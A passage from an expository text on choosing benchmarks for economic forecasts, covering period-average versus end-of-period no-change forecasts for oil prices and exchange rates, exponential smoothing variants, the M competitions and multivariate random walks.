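MSE of the seasonal no-change forecast = 12σ²

At one month, the seasonal forecast is better only if S(1) is more than 11σ². If the random walk moves by 2% in a typical month, the seasonal pattern has to move by more than 6.6%. Sales that jump by 20% every December, fall back in January and otherwise have no pattern would exceed this threshold, with a typical seasonal movement of 8.2%. A milder pattern may fall below it even if the pattern is easy to see on a chart.

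The ordinary and seasonal no-change forecasts are identical at twelve months, which gives a useful check. If a forecaster has wrongly used the ordinary one on seasonal data, the candidate forecast will tend to do well at three, six and nine months but lose much of its advantage at twelve.

A compromise is to add the average past change for that time of year to the last value. Each calendar month then has its own drift, estimated from only one observation per year. With eight years of data and no true seasonal pattern, estimating these drifts raises the one-month MSE by about an eighth.

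That drawback matters for series with no reason to be seasonal, such as exchange rates, where traders would exploit a predictable yearly swing until it disappeared. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), on the exchange rate between the American and Canadian dollars, nevertheless includes an exponential-smoothing benchmark with a twelve-month seasonal pattern, estimated from about eight years of data. Its main benchmark, a random walk without a seasonal pattern, is a better choice. A model might beat the seasonal benchmark only because the exchange rate isn't seasonal.

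### Which observation is the last one

Monthly figures for exchange rates and commodity prices are often averages of daily prices. A forecaster can predict next month's average using either last month's average (the period-average no-change forecast) or the price on that month's last trading day (the end-of-period no-change forecast).

Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel for 20 trading days and jumps to $90 on the 21st, the last of the month. The monthly average is $80.48. If the daily price follows a random walk, the best forecast for every day of the next month, and therefore for its average, is $90. The period-average benchmark would be more than $9 too low. Snudden (2023) points out in *Don't Ruin the Surprise* that a monthly average reflects less than 5% of a shock that arrives on the last day. Most of the shock appears in the next month's average, where it looks like new information even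 though traders have known about it for weeks.

To find out how much this matters on average, let the daily price x follow a random walk with n trading days in each month. The daily shocks e are independent and have a variance of 1. Day 0 is the last day of the old month, and days 1 to n make up the new one. A shock on the first day of the new month affects all n of its daily prices, a shock on the second day affects n − 1 of them, and so on. So

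next month's average − x(0) = e(1) + [(n−1)/n] e(2) + … + (1/n) e(n)

This is the error of the end-of-period forecast. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

MSE of the end-of-period forecast = (1² + 2² + … + n²)/n² = (n + 1)(2n + 1)/(6n)

The period-average forecast has the same error plus the gap between the last day's price and the old month's average. The gap consists of shocks from the old month. A shock on its last day is missing from n − 1 of the n prices in the average, a shock on the day before is missing from n − 2, and so on. The variance of the gap is therefore (1² + … + (n−1)²)/n², or (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n). Adding the two variances gives

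MSE of the period-average forecast = (2n² + 1)/(3n)

With 21 trading days in a month, the MSE is 7.5 for the end-of-period forecast and 14.0 for the period-average forecast, a ratio of 0.54. Each further month of horizon adds n unpredictable shocks, which raises both MSEs by n. The difference stays at 6.5, so it shrinks relative to the MSEs as the horizon lengthens.

| Months ahead | MSE, end of period | MSE, period average | MSE ratio | RMSE ratio | Direction right |
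|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 74% |
| 2 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 64% |
| 3 | 49.5 | 56.0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 61% |
| 6 | 112.5 | 119.0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 58% |
| 12 | 238.5 | 245.0 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 55% |

*Forecasts of the monthly average of a daily random walk with 21 trading days a month. MSEs are in units of the daily variance.*

The last column shows how often the end-of-period forecast correctly predicts whether the monthly average will rise or fall, assuming normally distributed shocks. The forecast is a rise if the last price is above the month's average and a fall if it is below. Nothing about this price is predictable, even though a 74% success rate would normally look like strong evidence of forecasting ability.

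Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020) report in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* that using the last daily value improves no-change forecasts of monthly or quarterly averages by up to 45%. The formulas give slightly larger improvements of 46% for a 21-day month and 49% for a 63-day quarter, with a limit of 50% for very long periods. The improvement is already 35% for a five-day week, so even a little averaging causes much of the loss in accuracy.

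For quarterly averages, a third option is to use the average of the quarter's last month. Under the same assumptions, the one-quarter-ahead MSE is 42.0 with the last quarter's average, 28.0 with the last month's average and 21.5 with the last day's price. A forecaster without daily data can therefore get most of the improvement from monthly data.

### The predictability that averaging creates

Economists have known about the underlying problem for a long time. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, showed that changes in the averages of a random walk are correlated with each other even though the changes in the random walk itself are not. A shock in the middle of March raises only part of March's average, so it contributes to the rise from February to March and again to the rise from March to April. From the same weights as before, the correlation between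 successive changes is

(n² − 1) / (4n² + 2)

which is 0.249 for 21 trading days and approaches 0.25 as n grows.

A model that uses only past monthly averages can exploit this correlation. The best such forecast adds about 0.27 of the latest forecast error to the last average. This is simple exponential smoothing with a smoothing parameter of 1.27, outside the usual range of 0 to 1. It lowers the MSE by about 7% at one month but by only 0.4% at twelve. A model that also uses the last day's price, or something closely related to it, can lower the MSE by up to 46% at one month.

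These gains are real if the aim is to forecast a monthly average, but they aren't evidence that the price itself is predictable. Traders can't profit from them because nobody can buy oil today at last month's average price. Economists call this spurious predictability. The end-of-period benchmark removes it because, if the price follows a random walk, nothing else known at the time can improve on that benchmark.

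### The oil-price reappraisal

Baumeister and Kilian's study of the real price of oil (the dollar price divided by the consumer price index) shows why the choice of no-change forecast matters. They reconstructed the data a forecaster would have had in each month from January 1991 to December 2010 and evaluated forecasts from January 1992 to June 2010. Their main candidates were VARs with four variables: the real oil price, world oil production, oil inventories and an index of global economic activity based on shipping rates. They forecast two prices, the average cost of imported crude oil to American refiners and the price of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the grade the news media usually quote.

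For the refiners' cost, a VAR with twelve lags had an MSE 25% lower than the no-change forecast at one month and 19% lower at three months. It had no advantage at nine months and a 3% advantage at twelve. For WTI, the best all-round model was a Bayesian VAR with 24 lags, which reduced the MSE by 14% at one month and 5% at a year. Baumeister and Kilian concluded that there was strong evidence that forecasters could beat the random walk in real time. They contrasted this with exchange rates and share prices, for which economists had found no such evidence.

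Their benchmark was the last monthly average. The next table compares their results for WTI with those expected from using the last day's price as the forecast, if the daily price were a random walk.

| Months ahead | Bayesian VAR, MSE ratio to period average | Last day's price, MSE ratio to period average (theory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
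| 12 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

At one month, the VAR captured less than a third of the improvement available from using the latest price. At longer horizons, its gains were about what averaging alone would produce. The 25% gain for the refiners' cost is also well below 46%. An ARMA model, which uses only past values and past errors of a single series, lowered the MSE for WTI by 6% to 8% at one month, about what Working's correlation implies. But it gained as much at twelve months, which averaging can't explain.

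The comparison relies on an assumption about daily prices, so it can't replace a test with actual month-end prices. Benmoussa and colleagues ran one in 2020, and Reinhard Ellwanger and Stephen Snudden ran another in 2023. The month-end price was significantly more accurate than the monthly average at horizons of up to a year. Ellwanger and Snudden found that, at the one-month horizon, every existing forecast that had beaten the monthly average did worse than the month-end price.

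Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden (2025) then replicated Baumeister and Kilian's study against the month-end benchmark in *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*. At short horizons, no model beat that benchmark consistently and significantly. Only forecasts based on oil futures prices consistently beat it, and only at longer horizons. In *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, futures-based forecasts had likewise beaten it only at horizons of more than six months.

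A newer set of VARs, from 2022, did no better when Ellwanger and Snudden tested it, also in 2025. They found no significant improvement on the month-end price at horizons under a year. They also found that the period-average benchmark distorted the test for equal accuracy at horizons of up to 18 months, even though the choice of benchmark changes the MSE by less than 3% that far ahead. The gains that economists report at long horizons are often only a few per cent, so a small built-in advantage can decide whether a result is significant.

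The reappraisal refuted the claim that models based on monthly averages could beat the month-end price at short horizons, but it doesn't prove that oil prices are unpredictable in the short run. Models estimated on monthly averages lack the last day's price, just as the old benchmark does, which puts them at a disadvantage against the month-end price. *The New Benchmark* reports that the same models improved considerably when estimated with closing prices. In *Carpe diem*, Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2026) added information from daily prices to models of the monthly average, which in some cases almost halved the forecast error compared with existing models. For the first time, model-based forecasts beat the month-end price at short horizons.

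Some economists still use the monthly average as the benchmark. Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis (2026), in *Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution*, give two reasons. They cannot construct a daily real price because it requires a consumer price index, which is monthly. Average prices also matter for policy, since they enter inflation forecasts and budgets.

Neither reason is strong. A forecaster can divide the last daily price by the latest estimate of the monthly index, and a 0.3% error in that estimate makes the real price wrong by the same percentage. If oil moves by 2% on a typical day, the last price differs from the month's average by about 5%, so the old benchmark introduces a much larger error than the new one. The second reason concerns what to forecast rather than which benchmark to use. Even for next month's average, the last day's price gives a better forecast than the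 old benchmark.

### Exchange rates in 83 countries

This criticism largely does not apply to Meese and Rogoff's comparison for exchange rates between pairs of currencies, because they forecast end-of-month values and used end-of-month benchmarks. It applies more to effective exchange rates. An effective rate is a trade-weighted average of a currency's value against those of its trading partners, and until recently economists had few daily figures for it.

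In *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, McCarthy and Snudden (2025) surveyed the research published or accepted up to 2023. They found 19 papers that forecast average effective rates and 18 that forecast average rates between two currencies, and all of them used a period-average benchmark.

McCarthy and Snudden built daily effective exchange rates, both nominal and real, to test whether the choice of no-change forecast mattered. For the real rates, which are adjusted for differences in consumer prices, they combined daily exchange rates with monthly price indices. Where the latest index had not yet come out, they assumed that inflation would continue at its last known rate. Each month's data set contained only what a forecaster could have known at the time. They forecast monthly averages for 83 countries at the end of each month from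 January 2004 to September 2022.

They began by comparing the two no-change forecasts with each other.

| Exchange rate | RMSE ratio, 1 month | RMSE ratio, 3 months | RMSE ratio, 12 months | Direction right, 1 month | Countries with a significantly lower MSE, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated daily random walk | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 74% | – |
| Nominal, against the dollar | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 71% | 96% |
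| Real, against the dollar | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 69% | 79% |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 72% | 59% |
| Real effective | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 69% | 46% |

*End-of-month no-change forecast compared with the month-average one. Ratios and success rates are medians across countries.*

Nominal rates against the dollar behave almost exactly as the random-walk formulas predict. The gains in RMSE are much smaller for effective rates, and McCarthy and Snudden take this as evidence that these rates are not random walks. The success rates make that conclusion slightly less certain. If changes were normally distributed, a forecast that gets the direction right 72% of the time should have an RMSE ratio of about 0.77, but the observed ratio is 0.96. A few very large errors probably dominate the RMSE for effective rates in many countries, for example when a trading partner's currency collapses.

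McCarthy and Snudden then tested simple autoregressions, which forecast a rate from its own past, against both benchmarks. Each model used monthly averages, month-end values or daily values. The next table gives the results for one of them, which forecasts each day of the coming month from daily data and averages the forecasts.

| Exchange rate | Beats month-average benchmark | Beats end-of-month benchmark |
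|---|---|---|
| Nominal, against the dollar | 74% | 3% |
| Real, against the dollar | 81% | 31% |
| Nominal effective | 54% | 37% |
| Real effective | 65% | 56% |

*Share of countries in which the daily model has a significantly lower MSE one month ahead, at the 5% level.*

For nominal rates against the dollar, changing the benchmark reduces the share of successes from 74% to 3%. A two-sided test at the 5% level would produce successes in about 2.5% of countries by chance, so almost all the apparent predictability came from averaging. For real effective rates, most of the predictability remains, and the same model significantly beats the random walk in more than half of the countries, in real time and with the stricter benchmark. When the model uses monthly averages as data, that share falls to 10%, so the choice of data matters for the candidate model as well as the benchmark.

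This is good evidence that some effective exchange rates are predictable at one month, but it doesn't show that the gains are large. For real rates against the dollar, the median RMSE ratio of the daily model to the month-average benchmark was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the end-of-month no-change forecast. In a typical country, the model was therefore no more accurate than the end-of-month forecast, although it was significantly more accurate in 31% of countries. The 83 results also aren't independent, because countries trade with each other and respond to the same global events. McCarthy and Snudden found similar results for countries with flexible exchange rates, so fixed currencies don't explain the pattern. Since every model used a single series, the study doesn't show whether a VAR could do better.

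Period-average benchmarks are still in use. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* averages the daily exchange rate over each month and uses the previous month's average as its random-walk forecast for the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026. If the daily rate is a random walk, even a model that uses only monthly averages starts with an expected advantage of about 7% over this benchmark at the one-month horizon.

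### When there is no last day

National GDP, consumer prices and the refiners' cost of imported oil have no daily records, so the last published figure is usually the only practical no-change forecast for these series. If the underlying series behaves like a random walk within the month or quarter, the forecaster can still allow for Working's correlation by adding about 0.27 of the latest forecast error to the last average. If a candidate beats the plain no-change forecast but loses to this adjusted version, its advantage over the plain forecast probably comes only from the effect of averaging.

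Statistical agencies also publish many figures late, so the last observation may be several months old at the forecast origin. Baumeister and Kilian had to fill gaps of up to six months in some of their series. They estimated the refiners' cost by assuming it had moved by the same percentage as the WTI price, which is available immediately. This was far more accurate than carrying the last published figure forward. The benchmark should start from the same estimate as the candidate, or the candidate will look better just because it includes recent price movements that anyone could have looked up.

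Forecasts made partway through a month need a similar adjustment. If k of the month's n trading days have passed, part of the average is already known, and the no-change forecast of that month's average becomes

[sum of the k known prices + (n − k) × latest price] / n

If the price has averaged $80 over the first 10 days of a 21-day month and the latest price is $84, the no-change forecast of that month's average is (10 × 80 + 11 × 84)/21, or $82.10. The forecast for every later month is $84.

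## Choosing the exponential-smoothing benchmark

Exponential smoothing is a better benchmark than the no-change forecast when the latest value contains temporary noise. An exchange rate at the close of trading contains little, but monthly inflation or a company's sales can jump for reasons that last only a month. For series like these, a multivariate model could beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin just by averaging out the noise, even if the other series added nothing to its accuracy.

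### Forecasting a noisy level

Exponential smoothing started as a practical rule. According to Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, Robert Brown devised it for the US Navy in the Second World War to track submarines. In the 1950s Milton Friedman assumed that consumers forecast their income in the same way. John Muth then asked, in 1960, for what kind of series this would be the best possible forecast. His answer was the local-level model:

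y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t)

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + η(t)

Here μ is the unobserved level and ε is the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio q is the variance of the level changes η divided by the variance of ε.

To find the best smoothing parameter, measure all variances in units of the noise variance, so that the noise has a variance of 1 and the level changes have a variance of q. Suppose that the forecaster's estimate of the level, just before y(t) arrives, has an error variance of p. The forecast error then has a variance of p + 1, of which p comes from the level and 1 from noise. The best response is to move the estimate by the level's share of the error:

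α = p / (p + 1)

This reduces the error variance of the estimate to p/(p + 1), which is also α. The level then moves again and adds q. After enough observations, the variance settles where these two steps balance, so p = α + q. Since p = α/(1 − α), it follows that

q = α² / (1 − α), or α = [√(q² + 4q) − q] / 2

Koopman (2016) derives the same relationship in *Local Level Model*. In an example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, the noise has five times the standard deviation of the level changes, so q is 0.04 and α is 0.18. Lang (1987) points out in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* that Muth's result was already a special case of a theorem in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis.

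The future level is as likely to rise as to fall, so the best forecast is the same at every horizon. The two benchmarks differ only in their starting point:

MSE of smoothing = α + hq + 1

MSE of the no-change forecast = 1 + hq + 1

In both lines, hq comes from future changes in the level, and the final 1 comes from noise in the value being forecast. The first term is the error variance of the starting point. The no-change forecast starts from the last observation, with all its noise, while smoothing starts from an estimate with an error variance of only α.

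| Signal-to-noise ratio q | Best α | Correlation of successive changes | MSE ratio, 1 step | MSE ratio, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.49 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.33 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

*MSE of exponential smoothing divided by MSE of the no-change forecast, if the data follow a local-level model.*

With q = 4, the two benchmarks nearly coincide, so the choice hardly matters. It matters a lot with q = 0.25, where a VAR can have a one-step MSE 20% lower than that of the no-change forecast but still about 10% higher than that of smoothing.

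### The equivalent ARIMA model

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know q, but the correlation between successive changes gives a rough idea of it. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* writes simple smoothing as a model with a single shock e(t), which is the one-step forecast error:

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) + e(t)

Since the level moves by α e(t), subtracting this equation for t − 1 from the same equation for t gives

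y(t) − y(t−1) = e(t) − (1 − α) e(t−1)

Statisticians call this an ARIMA(0,1,1) model (autoregressive integrated moving average). The numbers mean that the model has no autoregressive terms, describes the changes in the series and includes one past shock. When α is below 1, part of each shock reverses in the next period, so successive changes are negatively correlated. In the local-level model this correlation is −1/(q + 2), which lies between −0.5 and 0.

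The ARIMA form also gives a simple expression for the one-step MSE ratio of smoothing to no change:

MSE ratio = 1 / [1 + (1 − α)²]

The ratio can't fall below 0.5 as long as α is between 0 and 1. The formula also covers the previous section's monthly averages of daily prices, where the correlation between changes is positive and the best α is 1.27. It gives a ratio of 0.93, the same 7% gain found there. A negative correlation therefore points to noise and a positive one to averaging. The two effects can partly cancel in a monthly average of noisy daily figures, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that the underlying series is a random walk.

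Simple smoothing often forecasts well even when the data follow some other model. Gardner describes a simulation in which Rob Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) model and let an automatic procedure choose among three ARIMA forms, each with or without a constant. Because this more general method had several models to choose from, it often chose the wrong one, and its MSE was significantly higher than that of simple smoothing.

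### A fixed or an estimated smoothing parameter

Some forecasters set α in advance, often at a low value such as 0.1 or 0.2. If the best value is α and the forecaster uses a instead, then

one-step MSE relative to the best = 1 + (a − α)² / [a(2 − a)]

Suppose the best smoothing parameter is 0.39. Any value between 0.3 and 0.5 raises the MSE by less than 2%, but 0.2 raises it by 10% and 0.1 by 44%, which is more than the 37% increase from using the no-change forecast. If the series is really a random walk, smoothing with a parameter of 0.2 has 2.8 times the MSE of the no-change forecast. A candidate may therefore beat smoothing with a low fixed parameter only because that parameter was a bad choice.

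Estimating α adds little error by comparison. Under the approximation used earlier for regression coefficients, estimating one parameter raises the MSE by about 1/T, or 1% with 100 observations. At that sample size, estimation is worthwhile unless the best α is between about 0.9 and 1.1, where the no-change forecast is as good. Gardner sees no excuse any longer for arbitrary values, because a spreadsheet can search for the value that minimizes past squared errors. He also cites a study by Robert Fildes and colleagues of 261 telecommunications series, in which re-estimating the parameters at each forecast origin worked better than estimating them once or setting them arbitrarily.

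Other technical choices, such as the starting values and the measure of fit, seem to matter less. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, varied both on 1,001 series and found that out-of-sample accuracy hardly changed. This result is an average, so accuracy on an individual series with large outliers could still be sensitive to these choices.

### Holt's trend and the damped trend

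Simple smoothing, like the no-change forecast, falls behind a series that grows. Charles Holt's method of 1957 adds a slope b(t), which the forecaster updates in the same way as the level. The damped trend multiplies the slope by a factor φ (phi) each period so that it fades. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models*, write the two updates as

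ℓ(t) = α y(t) + (1 − α) [ℓ(t−1) + φ b(t−1)]

b(t) = β [ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)] + (1 − β) φ b(t−1)

and the forecast is

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) b(T)

With φ = 1, this is Holt's method, and the forecast is a straight line that continues at the current slope. With φ = 0, it reduces to simple exponential smoothing. With φ = 0.9, each period's change in the forecast is 90% of the previous one, so the total change never exceeds nine times the current slope.

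Holt's method risks extending a slope that arose by chance. Suppose the series is a random walk without drift, α is 1 and β is 0.1. The estimated slope is then a weighted average of past changes, and its variance is β/(2 − β) times the variance of one change, or about 5% of it. As with an estimated drift, the slope's contribution to the MSE grows with h², while the unavoidable part of the MSE grows only with h.

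| Periods ahead | Holt's trend | Damped trend (φ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| 24 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 60 | 4.16 | 1.04 |

*MSE divided by that of the no-change forecast, for a random walk without drift and β = 0.1.*

Using Holt's method when the no-change forecast would be more accurate raises the benchmark's MSE by 5% one period ahead and by 63% at twelve periods. A candidate that did no better than the no-change forecast would then have an MSE ratio of 0.61 against Holt's method at twelve periods, and its advantage would keep growing with the horizon, which looks like skill at long horizons. Damping the trend limits the increase in MSE to about 10%, although a strongly damped trend will lag behind a series that keeps growing.

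Damping can also have practical value. Gardner simulated a US Navy supply system of more than 50,000 items, using nine years of demand data, and found that the damped trend reduced the average delay in filling backorders by 19% compared with simple smoothing. The Navy chose to keep the delay the same and cut inventory by 7%, or $30 million.

### Theta: smoothing with half the trend

The Theta method, which Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos published in 2000, looked like something new. Its original description was complicated and confusing, according to *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. In 2003 Hyndman and Baki Billah showed that it is simple exponential smoothing with a drift equal to half the slope of a straight line through the data. If that slope is b, then

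ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b/2 + α e(t)

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T) + h × b/2

Gardner writes that nobody knows why half the slope should be better than any other drift. Halving may help because it is a crude form of shrinkage. If the true slope is μ and its estimate has standard error s, then, as with drift, leaving out the slope adds h²μ² to the MSE and using the full estimate adds h²s². Using half of it adds h²(μ² + s²)/4. Half is the best of the three when μ is between about 0.6 and 1.7 standard errors. Many short business and economic series probably have slopes in this range, where a trend is plausible but the data can't establish it. For a series with a long history of steady growth, halving the slope makes the forecasts too low.

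### Seasonal terms and automatic selection

A forecaster can handle a yearly pattern either by seasonally adjusting the data first or by smoothing a set of seasonal effects along with the level. An additive effect is a fixed amount, such as 500 extra sales every December, and a multiplicative effect is a percentage. Smoothing seasonal effects requires many more estimates. For a monthly series with a damped trend, Gardner counts 4 smoothing and damping parameters and 13 starting values. As with the seasonal no-change forecast, the pattern has to be strong enough to justify the extra estimates.

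Software can choose among these versions automatically. The usual procedure, ETS (for error, trend and seasonality), fits each version and keeps the one with the best score on an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. This spares the forecaster an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't always produce a benchmark that is harder to beat.

Gardner compared published results for ETS with those for a damped trend applied to every series, on data from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions. On the 1,001 M1 series, the average percentage error was 16.2% for the damped trend and 17.6% for ETS. At the 18-month horizon, the errors were 21.7% and 29.0%. On the M3 data, the damped trend was more accurate for yearly series (17.2% against 18.5%) and quarterly series (9.3% against 9.9%). For monthly series, ETS was slightly better at short horizons, and the two were practically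 equal overall.

Gardner, who helped develop the damped trend, admits that he can't explain the result. The large gap at long horizons suggests that ETS sometimes selected a trend that didn't last. The version he tested could choose among 24 models, including some with percentage growth that compounds forever. OTexts now leaves those trends out because they tend to forecast poorly, so a current version of ETS may do better than these figures suggest.

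### The M competitions

The main evidence on how smoothing compares with other methods comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized since 1982. The organizers hold back the last part of each series, and entrants forecast it.

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods at horizons of up to 18 months on the 1,001 M1 series, which came from firms, industries and countries and included 617 monthly series. Specialists ran each method. In the Box–Jenkins procedure, an expert chooses an ARIMA model by studying the data. This took more than an hour per series, so the specialist handled a sample of only 111. The organizers concluded that complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and that the ranking depended on the error measure and the horizon. In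 a later study of 60 M1 series that Gardner cites, simple smoothing came first overall, ahead of more general state-space models and expert-selected ARIMA models.

Paul Newbold argued in 1983 that a single competition couldn't settle such a complex issue, a criticism the organizers acknowledge in their own account, MOFC's *M1 competition*. The later competitions were partly a response to such doubts. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) extended the test to 3,003 series and 24 methods. M4 in 2018 had 100,000 series and 61 methods, according to the title of *The M4 Competition*. Both competitions used the no-change forecast for seasonally adjusted data as a benchmark.

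| Method | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change, seasonally adjusted | 15.5% | 13.6% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 14.3% | 13.1% |
| Holt's trend | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Damped trend | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Theta | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Winner of M4 | – | 11.4% |

*Average symmetric percentage error: the absolute error divided by the average of forecast and outcome.*

Simple smoothing improved on the no-change forecast by about 7% in M3 and 4% in M4. The damped trend and Theta roughly doubled those gains, and Theta had the lowest error of any M3 entry. Holt's undamped trend did worse than simple smoothing in both competitions by this measure, and in M4 it was slightly worse than the no-change forecast. Holt's method ranked better on scaled errors, so the choice of measure matters more for judging it than for judging damping.

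M4 was the first of these competitions in which a complex method clearly beat the smoothing family. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series at once. His forecasts were almost 10% more accurate than an average of simple, Holt and damped smoothing, whereas the best M3 entry had beaten the same average by only 4%. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone were all less accurate than the smoothing average, and only one of them beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

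In M5, which ended in 2020, machine-learning methods won outright. The data were daily sales at Walmart, in about 42,000 related series ranging from single products to whole states, together with prices and special events. The top entries used decision trees or neural networks trained across products, and the winner's error was about 22% lower than that of the best smoothing benchmark. But that benchmark, which smoothed each product's sales separately and added up the forecasts, still beat more than 90% of the several thousand teams.

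The competitions are indirect evidence for judging a VAR. The series in M1, M3 and M4 were mostly unrelated, so entrants could learn general patterns from them but had little chance to use one series' latest movements to forecast another. The M5 series were related, but entrants could also use prices and events, which smoothing ignores, so the M5 result doesn't isolate the value of links between series. Most of the rankings also rest on one forecast origin per series. An economic shock shortly after that date could affect hundreds of series together, so M3's 3,003 series are less informative than 3,003 independent series would be.

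### Smoothing since M5

Researchers still use the old competition data to test improvements. Smyl and colleagues developed a smoothing method for series that grow faster than a straight line but slower than a constant percentage. They report the best M3 results so far for a method that fits each series separately. *Extending the Theta forecasting method to GLMs, GAMs, GLMBoost and attention* (Moudiki, 2025) replaces parts of Theta with other regression methods and tests the results on about 28,000 series from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism competition. Moudiki calls them highly competitive with the original Theta. In both cases, the developers tested their own methods on data whose outcomes had been public for years, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on new series.

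Smoothing faces stronger competition from neural networks that were trained on many other series and can forecast a new one without further training. By 2025, the best of these networks were more accurate than ETS and Theta on broad test collections such as GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Those collections include many series on electricity use, web traffic and retail sales, which have strong repeating patterns. The advantage may be much smaller for a quarterly economic series with little more than a noisy level to estimate. Even where smoothing is no longer the most accurate method, it remains a useful benchmark because anyone can reproduce it and see exactly what it assumes.

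### A fair default

Simple exponential smoothing, with α re-estimated at each forecast origin, is a fair default for a series without steady growth. The estimate should be free to reach 1, so that the method can become the no-change forecast when the data contain no noise. For a series that grows, the damped trend is the safer choice, and Theta is a good alternative when the history is short. Holt's undamped trend is suitable only if there is reason to expect growth to continue at the same rate over the whole horizon. Seasonal data need either seasonal terms or a seasonal adjustment that uses only figures available at the forecast origin.

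The forecaster should choose the smoothing version before looking at the out-of-sample results, because with half a dozen available it is easy to find one that the candidate beats. Reporting the no-change forecast as well guards against this, since an estimated smoothing benchmark that does much worse than no change probably has an unsuitable trend or a poorly estimated parameter.

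## Univariate or multivariate versions of the benchmarks

The benchmarks so far forecast one series at a time, but each also has a multivariate version that forecasts several together, as a candidate model does. A multivariate random walk without drift makes the same point forecasts as separate random walks and differs only in the joint forecast distribution. Multivariate smoothing can also change the point forecasts, because a forecast error in one series may change the estimated level of another, but it has many more coefficients to estimate.

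### The multivariate random walk

Let y(t) now stand for the values of all N series at date t. The multivariate random walk is

y(t) = y(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is the list of N unpredictable changes. Their covariance matrix Σ has the variances of the changes on its diagonal and the covariances between them elsewhere.

In a multivariate random walk, each change has mean zero whatever the covariances are, so the forecast for every series is its own last value. If two prices usually rise together, knowing tomorrow's change in one would help forecast the other, but neither change is known today. The MSE for each series and every error ratio are therefore the same as with separate random walks. Adding drift doesn't change this, because estimating the drifts jointly or separately gives the same averages of past changes.

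The joint forecast distribution does differ. Suppose the prices of two grades of crude oil each have monthly changes with a standard deviation of $5, and the changes have a correlation of 0.9. A refiner who buys one grade and competes with users of the other cares about the spread, the difference between the two prices. Then

variance of the change in the spread = 25 + 25 − 2 × 0.9 × 25 = 5

The standard deviation is about $2.24. Treating the two prices as independent omits the last term and gives a variance of 50 and a standard deviation of $7.07, which is 3.2 times the correct value. For normally distributed changes, the 95% forecast interval for the spread one month ahead should be $4.40 either side of today's value, but assuming independence gives $13.90. The ratio is the same at every horizon because both variances grow in proportion to h.

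A benchmark made of independent random walks is too easy to beat in a test of joint forecasts. A candidate that made the same point forecasts but added the right correlation could assign the actual outcomes a probability density 2.3 times as high on geometric average. The score determines how much of this advantage appears in the results. *Modeling Volatility and Dependence of European Carbon and Energy Prices* uses the energy score, which can be weak at detecting wrong correlations, according to studies cited in *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework* (2021).

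The remedy is to estimate Σ from the changes before the forecast origin. With 60 months of data, the estimated standard deviation of the spread has a standard error of about 9%, which is much smaller than a threefold mistake. A forecaster who needs only the spread can instead treat it as a single random walk, which gives the same variance.

Estimating Σ gets harder as the number of series grows, because it has N(N+1)/2 distinct entries, or 55 for ten series. Small errors in a high correlation can also cause large errors in the estimated variance of a spread. Triantafyllopoulos (2008), in *Covariance Estimation for Multivariate Conditionally Gaussian Dynamic Linear Models*, simulated pairs of noisy series whose noise had a correlation of 0.950. After 100 observations, the average estimate of the correlation was 0.927, and the estimates implied a variance of 14.2 for the difference between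 the two noise terms, compared with a true value of 10. Part of the excess arose because the procedure started by assuming no correlation. After 500 observations, the implied variance had fallen to 11.1.

Forecasters who model many series often set some of the links between them to zero. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (West, 2019) describes a model of 30 mutual funds, whose covariance matrix has 465 distinct entries. In the versions the data supported best, only 20–30% of the pairs of funds were still related after accounting for the other funds.

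### Vector exponential smoothing

Vector exponential smoothing replaces the smoothing parameter α with a smoothing matrix A, a table of shares. For two series with forecast errors e₁ and e₂, the levels move as follows:

ℓ₁(t) = ℓ₁(t−1) + a₁₁ e₁(t) + a₁₂ e₂(t)

ℓ₂(t) = ℓ₂(t−1) + a₂₁ e₁(t) + a₂₂ e₂(t)

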